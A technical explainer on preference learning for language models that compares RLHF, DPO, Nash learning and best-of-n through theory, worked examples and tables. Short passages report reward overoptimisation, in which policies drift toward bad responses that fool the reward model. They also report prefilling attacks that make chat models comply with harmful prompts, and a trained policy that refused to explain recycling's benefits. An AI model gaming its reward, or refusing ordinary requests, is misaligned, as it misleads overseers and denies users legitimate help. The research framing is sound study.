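When people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, fitting a reward function to them finds the closest preferences that do. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that this fit minimises the KL divergence from the true preference probabilities to the predicted ones, averaged over the pairs in the data. DPO likewise finds only the closest fit available when its policy class is too small.

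They tested this on artificial data by altering Bradley-Terry preferences without changing the closest fit. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned rewards approached the same target for both the original and altered preferences. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the altered ones.

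The Bradley-Terry model fits preference pairs like Olmo 3's, in which a strong and a weak model answer the prompt independently. Pukdee and colleagues warn that it may fail when someone produces the chosen response by editing the rejected one.

The closest fit ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) for unlimited data in which all pairs are equally common. It holds because the best-fitting rewards correctly predict each response's average win rate, and a higher predicted win rate requires a higher reward. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that DPO's implicit rewards follow the same order, with each opposing response weighted by how often it appears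 in the data. The result requires unrestricted reward functions, and a linear reward model can't always produce this order (*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, 2024).

The Borda winner can lose to another response in a direct vote. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But red beats green by five to none, so red is the Borda winner, with seven wins to blue's six. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do.

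### Two groups of annotators

The table shows a case where two equally large groups each follow Bradley-Terry, but with different rewards. The groups' rewards come from an example by Shirali and colleagues. The fitted rewards are centred on zero and are for data in which every pair of responses is equally common. The policies are for β = 0.1 and a reference model that writes each response a third of the time.

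| Response | Reward, group 1 | Reward, group 2 | Average reward | Fitted reward | Best policy for the average | RLHF and DPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.619 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 0.03 | 0.993 | 0.316 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | −0.13 | 0.000 | 0.065 |

Across both groups, people prefer response 2 to response 1 50.2% of the time, 2 to 3 52.0% of the time, and 1 to 3 57.5% of the time. The log-odds sum to 0.23 around the triangle rather than zero, so no single reward function fits. Response 2 wins both of its comparisons and has the highest average reward, yet RLHF and DPO favour response 1 because it beats response 3 by more than response 2 does.

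The fitted rewards are also much closer together than the average rewards. Group 1 strongly prefers response 1 to response 2, and group 2 strongly prefers the opposite, so their labels almost cancel out. A label records which response the person preferred but not how strongly.

The result also depends on how often each response appears in the dataset. Shirali and colleagues point out that if response 3 makes up 2% of the dataset's responses, and responses 1 and 2 are equally common, DPO favours response 2. If response 3 makes up 4% instead, DPO favours response 1. More labels wouldn't remove this sensitivity.

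Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses by their average reward across people if the comparisons are anonymous. Knowing who gave each label can help. Shirali and colleagues construct a DPO-style loss that finds the right policy if every group labels every pair, but it uses only the pairs on which all groups agree. They prove that no loss of this kind can use the other pairs and still reliably find the right policy. A developer who trains a separate reward model for each group can average the scores and use all the data. Explicit reward models therefore have an advantage, but standard RLHF doesn't use it because it trains a single reward model.

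The groups can also be sets of comparisons judged by different criteria, rather than different people. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons judged by helpfulness with others judged by harmlessness, and the reward model's input doesn't include which criterion applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs in which one response complied with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to elicit harmful output. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher in 52% of cases, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. When they trained a model on both sets of labels to predict a range of scores for each response, then ranked responses by the low end of that range, the harmful response ranked higher in only 13% of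 cases, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

### Nash learning drops the scalar reward

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model. It takes two responses and estimates the probability that people prefer the first, so it can represent cycles. The method then looks for the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

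maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

This is a game between two policies, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. During training, the policy's reward for a response is the estimated probability that the response is preferred to an opponent's. In one version, the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the initial one.

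Munos and colleagues give an example with three groups. Group 1 always prefers response 2 to response 1, group 2 always prefers 1 to 3, group 3 always prefers 3 to 2, and everyone is indifferent about the other pairs. If the groups make up 31.3%, 34.3% and 34.3% of people, RLHF without a KL penalty would always write response 1. If group 1 became slightly larger than the others, RLHF would switch to always writing response 2. With the original group sizes, the Nash policy writes the three responses 34.3%, 34.3% and 31.3% of the time, and these shares change gradually with the group sizes.

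A KL penalty makes the contrast much smaller. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that writes each response equally often, RLHF would write response 1 only 40% of the time, because the fitted rewards are nearly equal. Liu and colleagues prove that, without a penalty, the Nash policy mixes responses exactly when no response beats all the others by majority vote.

According to *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a simple form of Nash learning in which the policy plays against itself is equivalent to online IPO, a method in the DPO family.

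### How far can the policy fall short?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average welfare a method can lose. In its model, each person gives each response a value between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability σ( s · (u(x) − u(y)) ), where u is that person's value and s is how consistently people choose what they value more. (The paper writes β for s, but this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any allowed policy could achieve to the average value of the method's policy.

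If people choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, s is about 4.6. The table gives the distortion with unlimited comparisons.

| Setting | Nash learning | RLHF and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on KL divergence | 2.34 | more than 2.34, at most 5.5 |
| KL limit, responses in each pair drawn independently | 2.34 | can grow exponentially with s |
| KL limit, responses in each pair not independent | 2.34 | no upper limit |

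No method can guarantee better than 2.34 if each person labels only one pair. Suppose 19% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 81% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Each pair then splits people almost exactly 50:50, so the labels can't distinguish A from the others, even though A's average value is 0.19 and theirs is 0.08. All the log-odds are zero, so these preferences pass the triangle test. Bradley-Terry can fit the labels perfectly without identifying the response that is best on average.

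RLHF and DPO can do worse than this if the data differ greatly from what the policy can write. In an example adapted from Gölz and colleagues, 96% of people value A at 0.22, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 4% value only B, at 1. People prefer A to B 70% of the time. But A beats C in 4.6% of comparisons and B beats C in 4.9%, because the 4% strongly prefer B to C. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, B therefore gets a higher reward than A. If the reference model also almost never writes C, the KL limit effectively restricts the policy to A and B. RLHF and DPO then favor B, which has an average value of 0.04, over A, which averages 0.21.

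The example needs extreme data, with C more than 110 times as common as A or B. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF and DPO can perform under a KL limit when the pairs come from the reference model. All these figures are worst cases, so they don't show that Nash learning produces better models in practice.

### Why do both methods still improve models?

The Borda result implies that a response's fitted reward rises with its win rate against the dataset's responses. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that rises with this reward. This moves probability towards responses with higher win rates, which can't lower the average win rate. With unlimited data, independently drawn pairs and exact optimisation, RLHF and DPO therefore can't reduce the policy's win rate against the dataset, even if preferences contain many cycles.

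In the example with two groups, this win rate rises from 50% to 51.5% and the average reward from 4.50 to 4.63, although the best policy would reach an average reward of 5.00. But a higher win rate doesn't guarantee greater welfare. In the example with A, B and C, a reference model that writes A and B equally often has an average value of 0.12. Training reduces that average to 0.04 while slightly raising the win rate against C.

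Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted rewards also rank responses by their average value to people if disagreement acts like random noise that is independent and equally spread for every response. This assumption may describe careless labeling reasonably well, but it doesn't describe groups with opposing tastes.

Another explanation, from *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), is that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly and its probabilities need not be accurate. That is true for best-of-n sampling, which depends only on the ranking. It is only partly true for RLHF and DPO, because the size of each reward difference, divided by β, determines how far the policy moves.

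It is also possible that most training pairs differ in ways that nearly everyone judges alike, such as whether an answer follows the instructions. The triangle-curl would then be small, and Bradley-Terry would be a good approximation. This is still a conjecture, because Wills and colleagues leave it to future work to develop methods for estimating the triangle-curl from data.

InstructGPT's labelers may have disagreed because they all found many pairs hard to judge, or because they held firm but opposing views. Agreement rates can't distinguish these cases. Researchers would need repeated judgements from the same people.

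## How much of the improvement was already in the starting model?

RLHF and DPO both aim for a policy that is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted. This suggests that training mainly selects among responses the starting model could already write. Sampling experiments show that selection alone could produce win rates like those reported for both methods. Researchers disagree about whether training can also add abilities, and most of the evidence comes from mathematics and code, not from human preferences.

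### The reference model as a prior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula for the optimum as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

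Under Bradley-Terry, exp(r(A) − r(B)) is the odds that a person prefers A to B. With β = 1, the optimal policy therefore multiplies the prior odds by the preference odds. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by the tenth power of the preference odds, which is equivalent to counting the same evidence ten times. If 73% of people prefer A, the preference odds are 2.7 to 1, and their tenth power is about 22,000.

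Korbak and colleagues argue that RLHF succeeds because of the KL term and not because it maximises reward. Without that term, the best policy produces only the highest-reward response. They also point to Generative Distributional Control, which fits a target distribution by minimising a forward KL divergence. It gets results comparable to RLHF's, although its objective isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning. Like DPO, it shows that reinforcement learning isn't essential. But the reward still determines which responses gain probability, so the KL term can't explain the success by itself.

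Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account did not explain why reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF. The formula does predict this in a simple case. If the reference model's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the optimal policy raises the average reward by exactly s · √(2 · KL). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites a later proof that square-root growth is also an upper limit.

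The posterior is the policy that training would reach if it converged. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that, in practice, an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

### How far can reweighting go?

If all rewards lie between 0 and R, then Z is at least 1, so the optimal policy can't make any response more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it is under the starting model. The limit from the Hamiltonian cycle example therefore holds for every response.

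With R = 1 and β = 0.1, no response can become more than about 22,000 times as likely. The table shows the effect when correct responses get a reward of 1 and all others get 0.

| Chance of a correct response before training | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 | Optimum, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.27% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000003% | 0.002% | 33% |

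At typical settings, then, reweighting alone could turn a response that nobody would ever see into a common one. The limit applies only to the exact optimum for a bounded reward. DPO's implicit rewards are unbounded, and some recent reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks drops the KL penalty.

### Best-of-n sampling as a yardstick

Korbak and colleagues point out that a developer can also approximate the posterior without training, by changing how the model generates text. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) relies on this equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for black-box agents. Best-of-n sampling, a simple method of this kind, changes no weights and returns only text the reference model wrote, so its win rate shows how much selection alone can achieve.

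*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that best-of-n's win rate against the reference model is at most n/(n + 1). If we draw n + 1 responses from the reference model, give n of them to best-of-n and leave one for the reference model, each is equally likely to be the best, so the reference model wins one time in n + 1. The win rate is lower only when responses tie, which is rare if each possible response has a low probability. The argument assumes that the judge always agrees with the reward model's ranking.

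They also show that a common formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model, log n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper bound, though earlier papers treated it as exact. If a model has only two possible responses, each with a probability of 50%, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when n is small enough that the same response is unlikely to appear twice.

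| n | Highest win rate | Highest KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 128 | 99.2% | 3.86 |

Best-of-4 wins almost as often as any policy could at the same divergence. If no two responses tie, it wins 80.0% of the time, while the best possible policy at its divergence of 0.64 would win 80.4%. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n is also close to optimal for win rate among methods that only sample and score responses, although it is suboptimal for expected reward.

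In experiments, best-of-n has often matched or beaten trained policies. Beirami and colleagues cite three studies from 2023 and 2024 in which its win rates at a given KL divergence were at least as high as those of KL-regularised reinforcement learning. But in Rafailov and colleagues' dialogue experiment, DPO did at least as well as best-of-128.

The formula also gives rough best-of-n equivalents for other published results. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), iterative DPO beat its base model 87% of the time after two rounds and 91% after three. Under ideal ranking, best-of-7 and best-of-10 sampling from the base model would match those win rates. InstructGPT's 73% win rate against a supervised model of the same size corresponds to best-of-3.

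Human judges disagree, so it would take more samples to reach a given win rate with them. In the earlier example with U, V and W, best-of-4 wins 77% of the time if the judge always prefers the higher reward, but only 67% if judges follow Bradley-Terry. Even so, these win rates don't require responses that the starting model would almost never write.

This doesn't prove that training works by selection alone. In Song and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the DPO policy had a KL divergence of 69 from the reference model. Best-of-n would need at least 10^30 samples to diverge that much. Training can therefore change a policy far more than a high win rate requires.

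### The argument from zero probability

Lv and colleagues claim to prove that RLHF can't extend a model's capabilities. They define a model as capable of answering a question if it gives the correct answer a probability above zero. In their account, the optimal policy reweights the reference model's probabilities, and reweighting can't raise a probability of zero.

The reasoning is valid, but the definition makes the conclusion trivial. Softmax gives every response some probability, so by this definition even a network with random weights can already answer every question, and no training method could add a capability. Some sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens, but training can raise a token's probability until the sampler includes it.

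In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore ask what a model can produce within a fixed number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^n. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 23% chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts and a 64% chance within 1,024. If a model fails 8,192 times in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that s is below about 1 in 2,700.

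A low probability of success does create a practical obstacle for reinforcement learning. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every response in a GRPO group fails, all the advantages are zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. With eight samples and a success rate of one in a million, this happens more than 99.999% of the time. In the table above, the optimal policy solves such a problem 2.2% of the time when β = 0.1, but training would almost never sample the correct response it needs to reinforce.

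This obstacle doesn't apply to offline DPO if a stronger model wrote the chosen response, as in part of Olmo 3's data. The view that training only selects therefore fits RLHF better than it fits DPO on a stronger model's data.

### What repeated sampling shows

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for selection. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

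For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises one success rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Base models can reach correct answers through valid reasoning, not just lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved. They found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. They also found that the base model gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, although they tested this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts.

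Wu and colleagues compared models question by question, allowing up to 16,384 attempts at each. Out of about 3,400 questions, one 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 48 that its starting model had never solved, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance accounts for some of these changes, because a model can miss a question that it rarely solves, but it wouldn't make losses so much more common than gains. Selection can also be valuable in this model family. On hard graph-colouring problems, training raised the success rate for a single attempt from 12% to 96%, although the starting model could solve all of them within 2,048 attempts.

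Other experiments have extended what models can solve by changing the training recipe. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used families of problems that the starting model never solved in its allotted attempts. Training began with dense rewards, which give credit for partial progress, and then switched to pass-or-fail rewards. The models suddenly went from failing these problems to mastering them, though they still failed on test problems that required a qualitatively different approach.

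In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found the problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This shows that very little outside help can extend the range of problems a model can solve. It isn't evidence that reinforcement learning can do so alone, because the teacher supplied solutions that the policy couldn't find.

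All these experiments used checkable answers, and most used models with at most 32 billion parameters. Pass@k has no equivalent for human preferences, because a response is rarely just right or wrong. Preference-based RLHF might add even less than these runs did, since its reward model provides no new information about what people want. This is an inference from the checkable case that nobody in this debate has tested.

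### Selecting strategies and combining skills

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which strategies a model knew before reinforcement learning. They replaced numbers with unfamiliar symbols and gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model two kinds of arithmetic problem. One kind required finding the result of a series of steps, which is suited to working forwards. The other gave the result and required finding the starting value, which is suited to working backwards.

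Researchers fine-tuned separate models on forward solutions, backward solutions, or a random mixture of both. All three solved about 80% of the problems. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, but the mixed model reached at least 95%. No new strategies appeared. The mixed model had learned which strategy to use for each kind of problem, and it also made fewer mistakes when it had picked the right one, so its improvement came from both better selection and better execution.

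Making a model more reliable at steps it can already do can still produce whole solutions that it almost never produced before. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time solves the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. The formula for the optimum treats each response as a separate item, so it doesn't capture how practice on easier problems improves steps that harder problems share.

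Whether models learn to combine skills seems to depend on what they are trained on. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills. They usually became good at each one but often failed on problems that required two together. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. After reinforcement learning on these pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks, though training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills.

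*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. It classified each solution by the structure of its calculation. After reinforcement learning, models solved larger puzzles than those in training and used structures they hadn't practised. Pass@k doesn't reveal the new structures, because it records only whether an answer is correct.

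### What changes inside the model

Work on toxic language also suggests that training can leave old behaviour in place. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) identified parts of GPT-2 that promote toxic words. DPO barely changed these parts, but it made small changes elsewhere that kept them from activating. The researchers could bring the toxic output back by making these parts easier to activate.

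*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025) revised that explanation after examining four models. Reducing the activity of the toxic neurons accounted for at most about a quarter of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across many other neurons.

Safety training can also be shallow in the sense that it mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) found this pattern when comparing chat models with their base models on harmful prompts. A base model became much safer if the researchers started its response with the opening words of a refusal, while a chat model often complied if they started its response with those of a harmful answer.

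The optimum that RLHF and DPO share can produce this pattern. It changes a token's probability only if that token affects the reward the rest of the response is likely to get. If the opening words of a refusal already ensure a high reward, the optimal policy continues exactly as the reference model would. The same is true after a harmful opening if every likely continuation is equally bad. The optimal policy is more likely than the reference model to switch to a refusal after a harmful opening only if the reward model scores a late refusal higher than full compliance.

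Few studies directly compare how RLHF and DPO change a model internally. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each connection between a network's components contributed to its output on mathematics problems. In the longest samples they tested from the GSM8K benchmark, the average strength of these connections was 13% higher after GRPO in one model, 20% higher after PPO in another, and 1% lower after DPO in a third. Activity also became more varied after PPO and GRPO, but not consistently after DPO.

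Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to fresh samples. But the models came from different families and were trained on different data, so the algorithm may not be the cause. The DPO model was also trained over several rounds with refreshed data, which makes it a poor example of purely offline training. None of the models learned from human preferences.

The safety experiment by Haldar and colleagues is a closer comparison because DPO and GRPO started from the same Qwen model. But the separation they measured doesn't show whether the two methods changed the same parts of the network.

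## Which failures do the methods share, and which belong to DPO?

If RLHF and DPO work because they share an objective, they should also share failures. A failure of only one method must come from something outside the objective, such as the loss, the data or how training proceeds. Both methods can produce worse responses when training goes too far, and both tend to make responses longer and less varied. DPO can also make the chosen responses in its dataset much less likely while its loss improves. The shared objective explains part of this drop in probability, but not which responses become more likely instead.

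### Quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy pursues an imperfect reward too far. Human labels are expensive, so a "gold-standard" reward model played the part of people. It labelled the comparisons used to train a second reward model, the proxy. The researchers then optimised against the proxy and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this formula:

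gold score = d · (a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. If b were 0, the score would keep growing with the square root of the KL divergence, but when b is positive, the score peaks and then falls. It returns to its starting level once the divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak, whatever the constants are.

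The optimum that RLHF and DPO share produces the same kind of hump if the learned reward contains an error. Suppose 60% of the reference model's responses are ordinary, 39% are good, and 1% are bad but look impressive. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, but the learned reward for the bad responses is 2.

| β | KL divergence | Probability of the bad response | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
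|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 1% | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 4% | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 14% | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 1.62 | 41% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 3.31 | 79% | 1.79 | −0.58 |

RLHF reaches these policies if its reward model makes the error. DPO reaches them if the labels themselves overrate the bad response.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO, IPO and SLiC to train Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the results with the summaries in the dataset. All three methods showed the hump, with the win rate rising and then falling as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a weak constraint peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model began to get worse almost immediately, while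 the larger ones were more robust. IPO was less prone to this decline and stayed closer to the reference model at the same β, as Tang and colleagues' analysis of the losses predicts.

Gao and colleagues' formula also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence. But a parabola in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the result is stronger evidence for a hump-shaped curve than for that particular formula.

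The same curve can have different causes in RLHF and DPO. In RLHF, the policy writes responses unlike those the reward model trained on, and the reward model may overrate them. DPO never scores new responses, but its loss leaves their probabilities almost unconstrained. Rafailov and colleagues showed this with a small artificial task whose data contained a single preference between two sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

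Newer experiments show both versions of the problem. In the 2026 safety experiment by Haldar and colleagues, the policy that refused to explain the benefits of recycling was trained with GRPO against a learned reward model. The clearest recent evidence of the problem in DPO concerns length.

### Longer responses

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that the chosen response is usually the longer one. A reward fitted to such labels can learn to favour length, whether it is a separate model, as in RLHF, or implicit in the policy, as in DPO. In RLHF, length accounted for about a third of the advantage over supervised training that Stiennon and colleagues measured. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues in which responses kept getting longer after the win rate had stopped improving.

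In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) tracked response length and win rate while training Pythia-6.9B on the HH-RLHF dataset. With DPO, responses became much longer and the win rate fell substantially. The judge's instructions called for concise answers, so part of the fall was due to the added length. KTO, which learns from single responses, also more than doubled the average response length, and its win rate fell by 6.64%. Length can therefore grow even when the loss doesn't compare two responses.

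Penalising length doesn't solve the wider problem. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, the win rate still rose and then fell, so the policy must have been exploiting features other than length too. The penalty may even have made the fall worse.

They also argue that weaker models rely more on length, because length explained more of the variation in those models' implicit rewards. But they measured these rewards on text the policy itself had written, where the log-ratio between policy and reference model tends to add up from token to token. Longer responses would therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards even if training had taught the policy nothing about length. The differences between model sizes are more informative than the correlation itself.

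### Less varied responses

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the loss of variety after reinforcement learning can be a correct solution to the training problem. The argument rests on the formula for the optimum, where the odds of response A over response B are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

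Suppose A and B are both good responses, and a developer wants the model to write each often. The table gives the optimal probability of A in three cases.

| β | Equally common at first, A scores 0.1 higher | A nine times as common, equal scores | A nine times as common, B scores 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 90% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 90% | 77% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 90% | 0.04% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | 90% | almost 0% |

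When β is small, a small difference in reward becomes a very large difference in probability. If the rewards are equal, changing β doesn't make the rarer response relatively more common. In the last column, the two responses are equally likely only when β is about 0.046, so getting a policy that writes both depends on happening to choose β near that value.

Small values of β, such as 0.001, are common in reinforcement learning, but ordinary preference training can have the same problem. If 55% of people prefer response A to response B, the model starts out producing both equally often, and β = 0.1, then a model at the shared optimum produces A 88% of the time. This prediction applies to DPO as well as RLHF, although the experiments by GX-Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning.

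Raheja and Pochhi's *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* attributes this collapse to KL penalties that are too strong, but the formula shows that a stronger penalty keeps the policy's variety closer to the reference model's. Their own theorem also predicts collapse when there is no penalty.

A more serious disagreement concerns the direction of the KL divergence. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies tasks where answers are either right or wrong, and traces the loss of variety to the reverse KL divergence from the policy to its target. If no available policy can match a varied target, minimising this divergence tends to favour concentrating on part of the target over covering all of it. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also describes the choice of divergence as a neglected way to prevent the loss of performance over many attempts.

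GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a sufficiently flexible policy can match the target under either divergence, so the shape of the target matters more than the choice of divergence. They also show that a forward KL penalty in the RLHF objective doesn't guarantee variety. In the first case in the table, this penalty would give A a probability of 71% at β = 0.1 and 99.5% at β = 0.001. The explanations are compatible, because a network could have a narrow target and still fail to cover the variety that target has.

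*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward mode collapse to the reward term, which the KL penalty only opposes. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing that outcome. Without a KL penalty, the policy then produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the rewards of all responses above a quality threshold. Each gets the reward of a common good response, plus β times the log of how many times rarer it is than that response under the reference model. The extra reward exactly offsets the rarity, so the optimum gives all the good responses the same probability. In their experiments with language models and models that design molecules, this improved both quality and variety. Because the method changes the target, these results support the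 view that the usual target is part of the problem.

### The loss can improve while both probabilities fall

Because DPO's loss depends only on the margin, very different policies can have the same loss. Suppose the chosen response starts with a log-probability of −10 and the rejected one with −12. The table shows two policies that training with β = 0.1 could produce.

| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | DPO loss |
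|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −10 | −12 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both fall | −15 | −25 | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| Only the rejected response falls | −7 | −17 | 0.8 | 0.37 |

In the second row, the policy has become about 150 times less likely to write the response people chose. The loss is still as low as in the third row, because the rejected response has become about 440,000 times less likely.

The two responses together had only about 0.005% of the policy's probability at the start, so losing it does little harm directly. But the same updates may also lower the probability of similar good responses and raise that of bad ones.

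### Would RLHF show the same fall?

The chosen responses can become less likely even when training succeeds. In the earlier example with U, V and W, suppose β = 0.1 and each pair consists of two different responses from the reference model. At the exact optimum that RLHF and DPO share, the average log-probability of the chosen responses is 5.8 lower than at the start, and that of the rejected ones is 13.9 lower. V is often chosen over U, for example, but the optimal policy writes W almost every time, so V becomes much less likely.

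Rafailov and colleagues give a more general reason. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO. If the reference model has learned their distribution well, then:

average of log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) ≈ −KL( π_ref ‖ π )

Any movement away from such a reference model therefore lowers the chosen responses' average log-probability. This calculation doesn't depend on how the policy was trained, so the same fall should also occur under PPO. In experiments with direct methods, the win rate first improved and then got worse as this average fell.

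These experiments didn't include PPO, so the prediction for RLHF rests on the algebra. In *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with PPO. At intervals during training, they measured whether each part of the update moved the policy towards the responses it would write at the end. In DPO, lowering the probability of rejected responses had a weak influence at first but gradually came to dominate. In PPO, raising the probability of good responses set the direction, while lowering that of bad ones mainly helped the policy explore. This suggests that lowering probabilities shapes DPO's final policy more than PPO's, but it isn't a measurement of the chosen responses' probability.

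### Where the lost probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen responses' probability. The displacement is benign if equally good responses become more likely instead, and catastrophic if much worse ones do.

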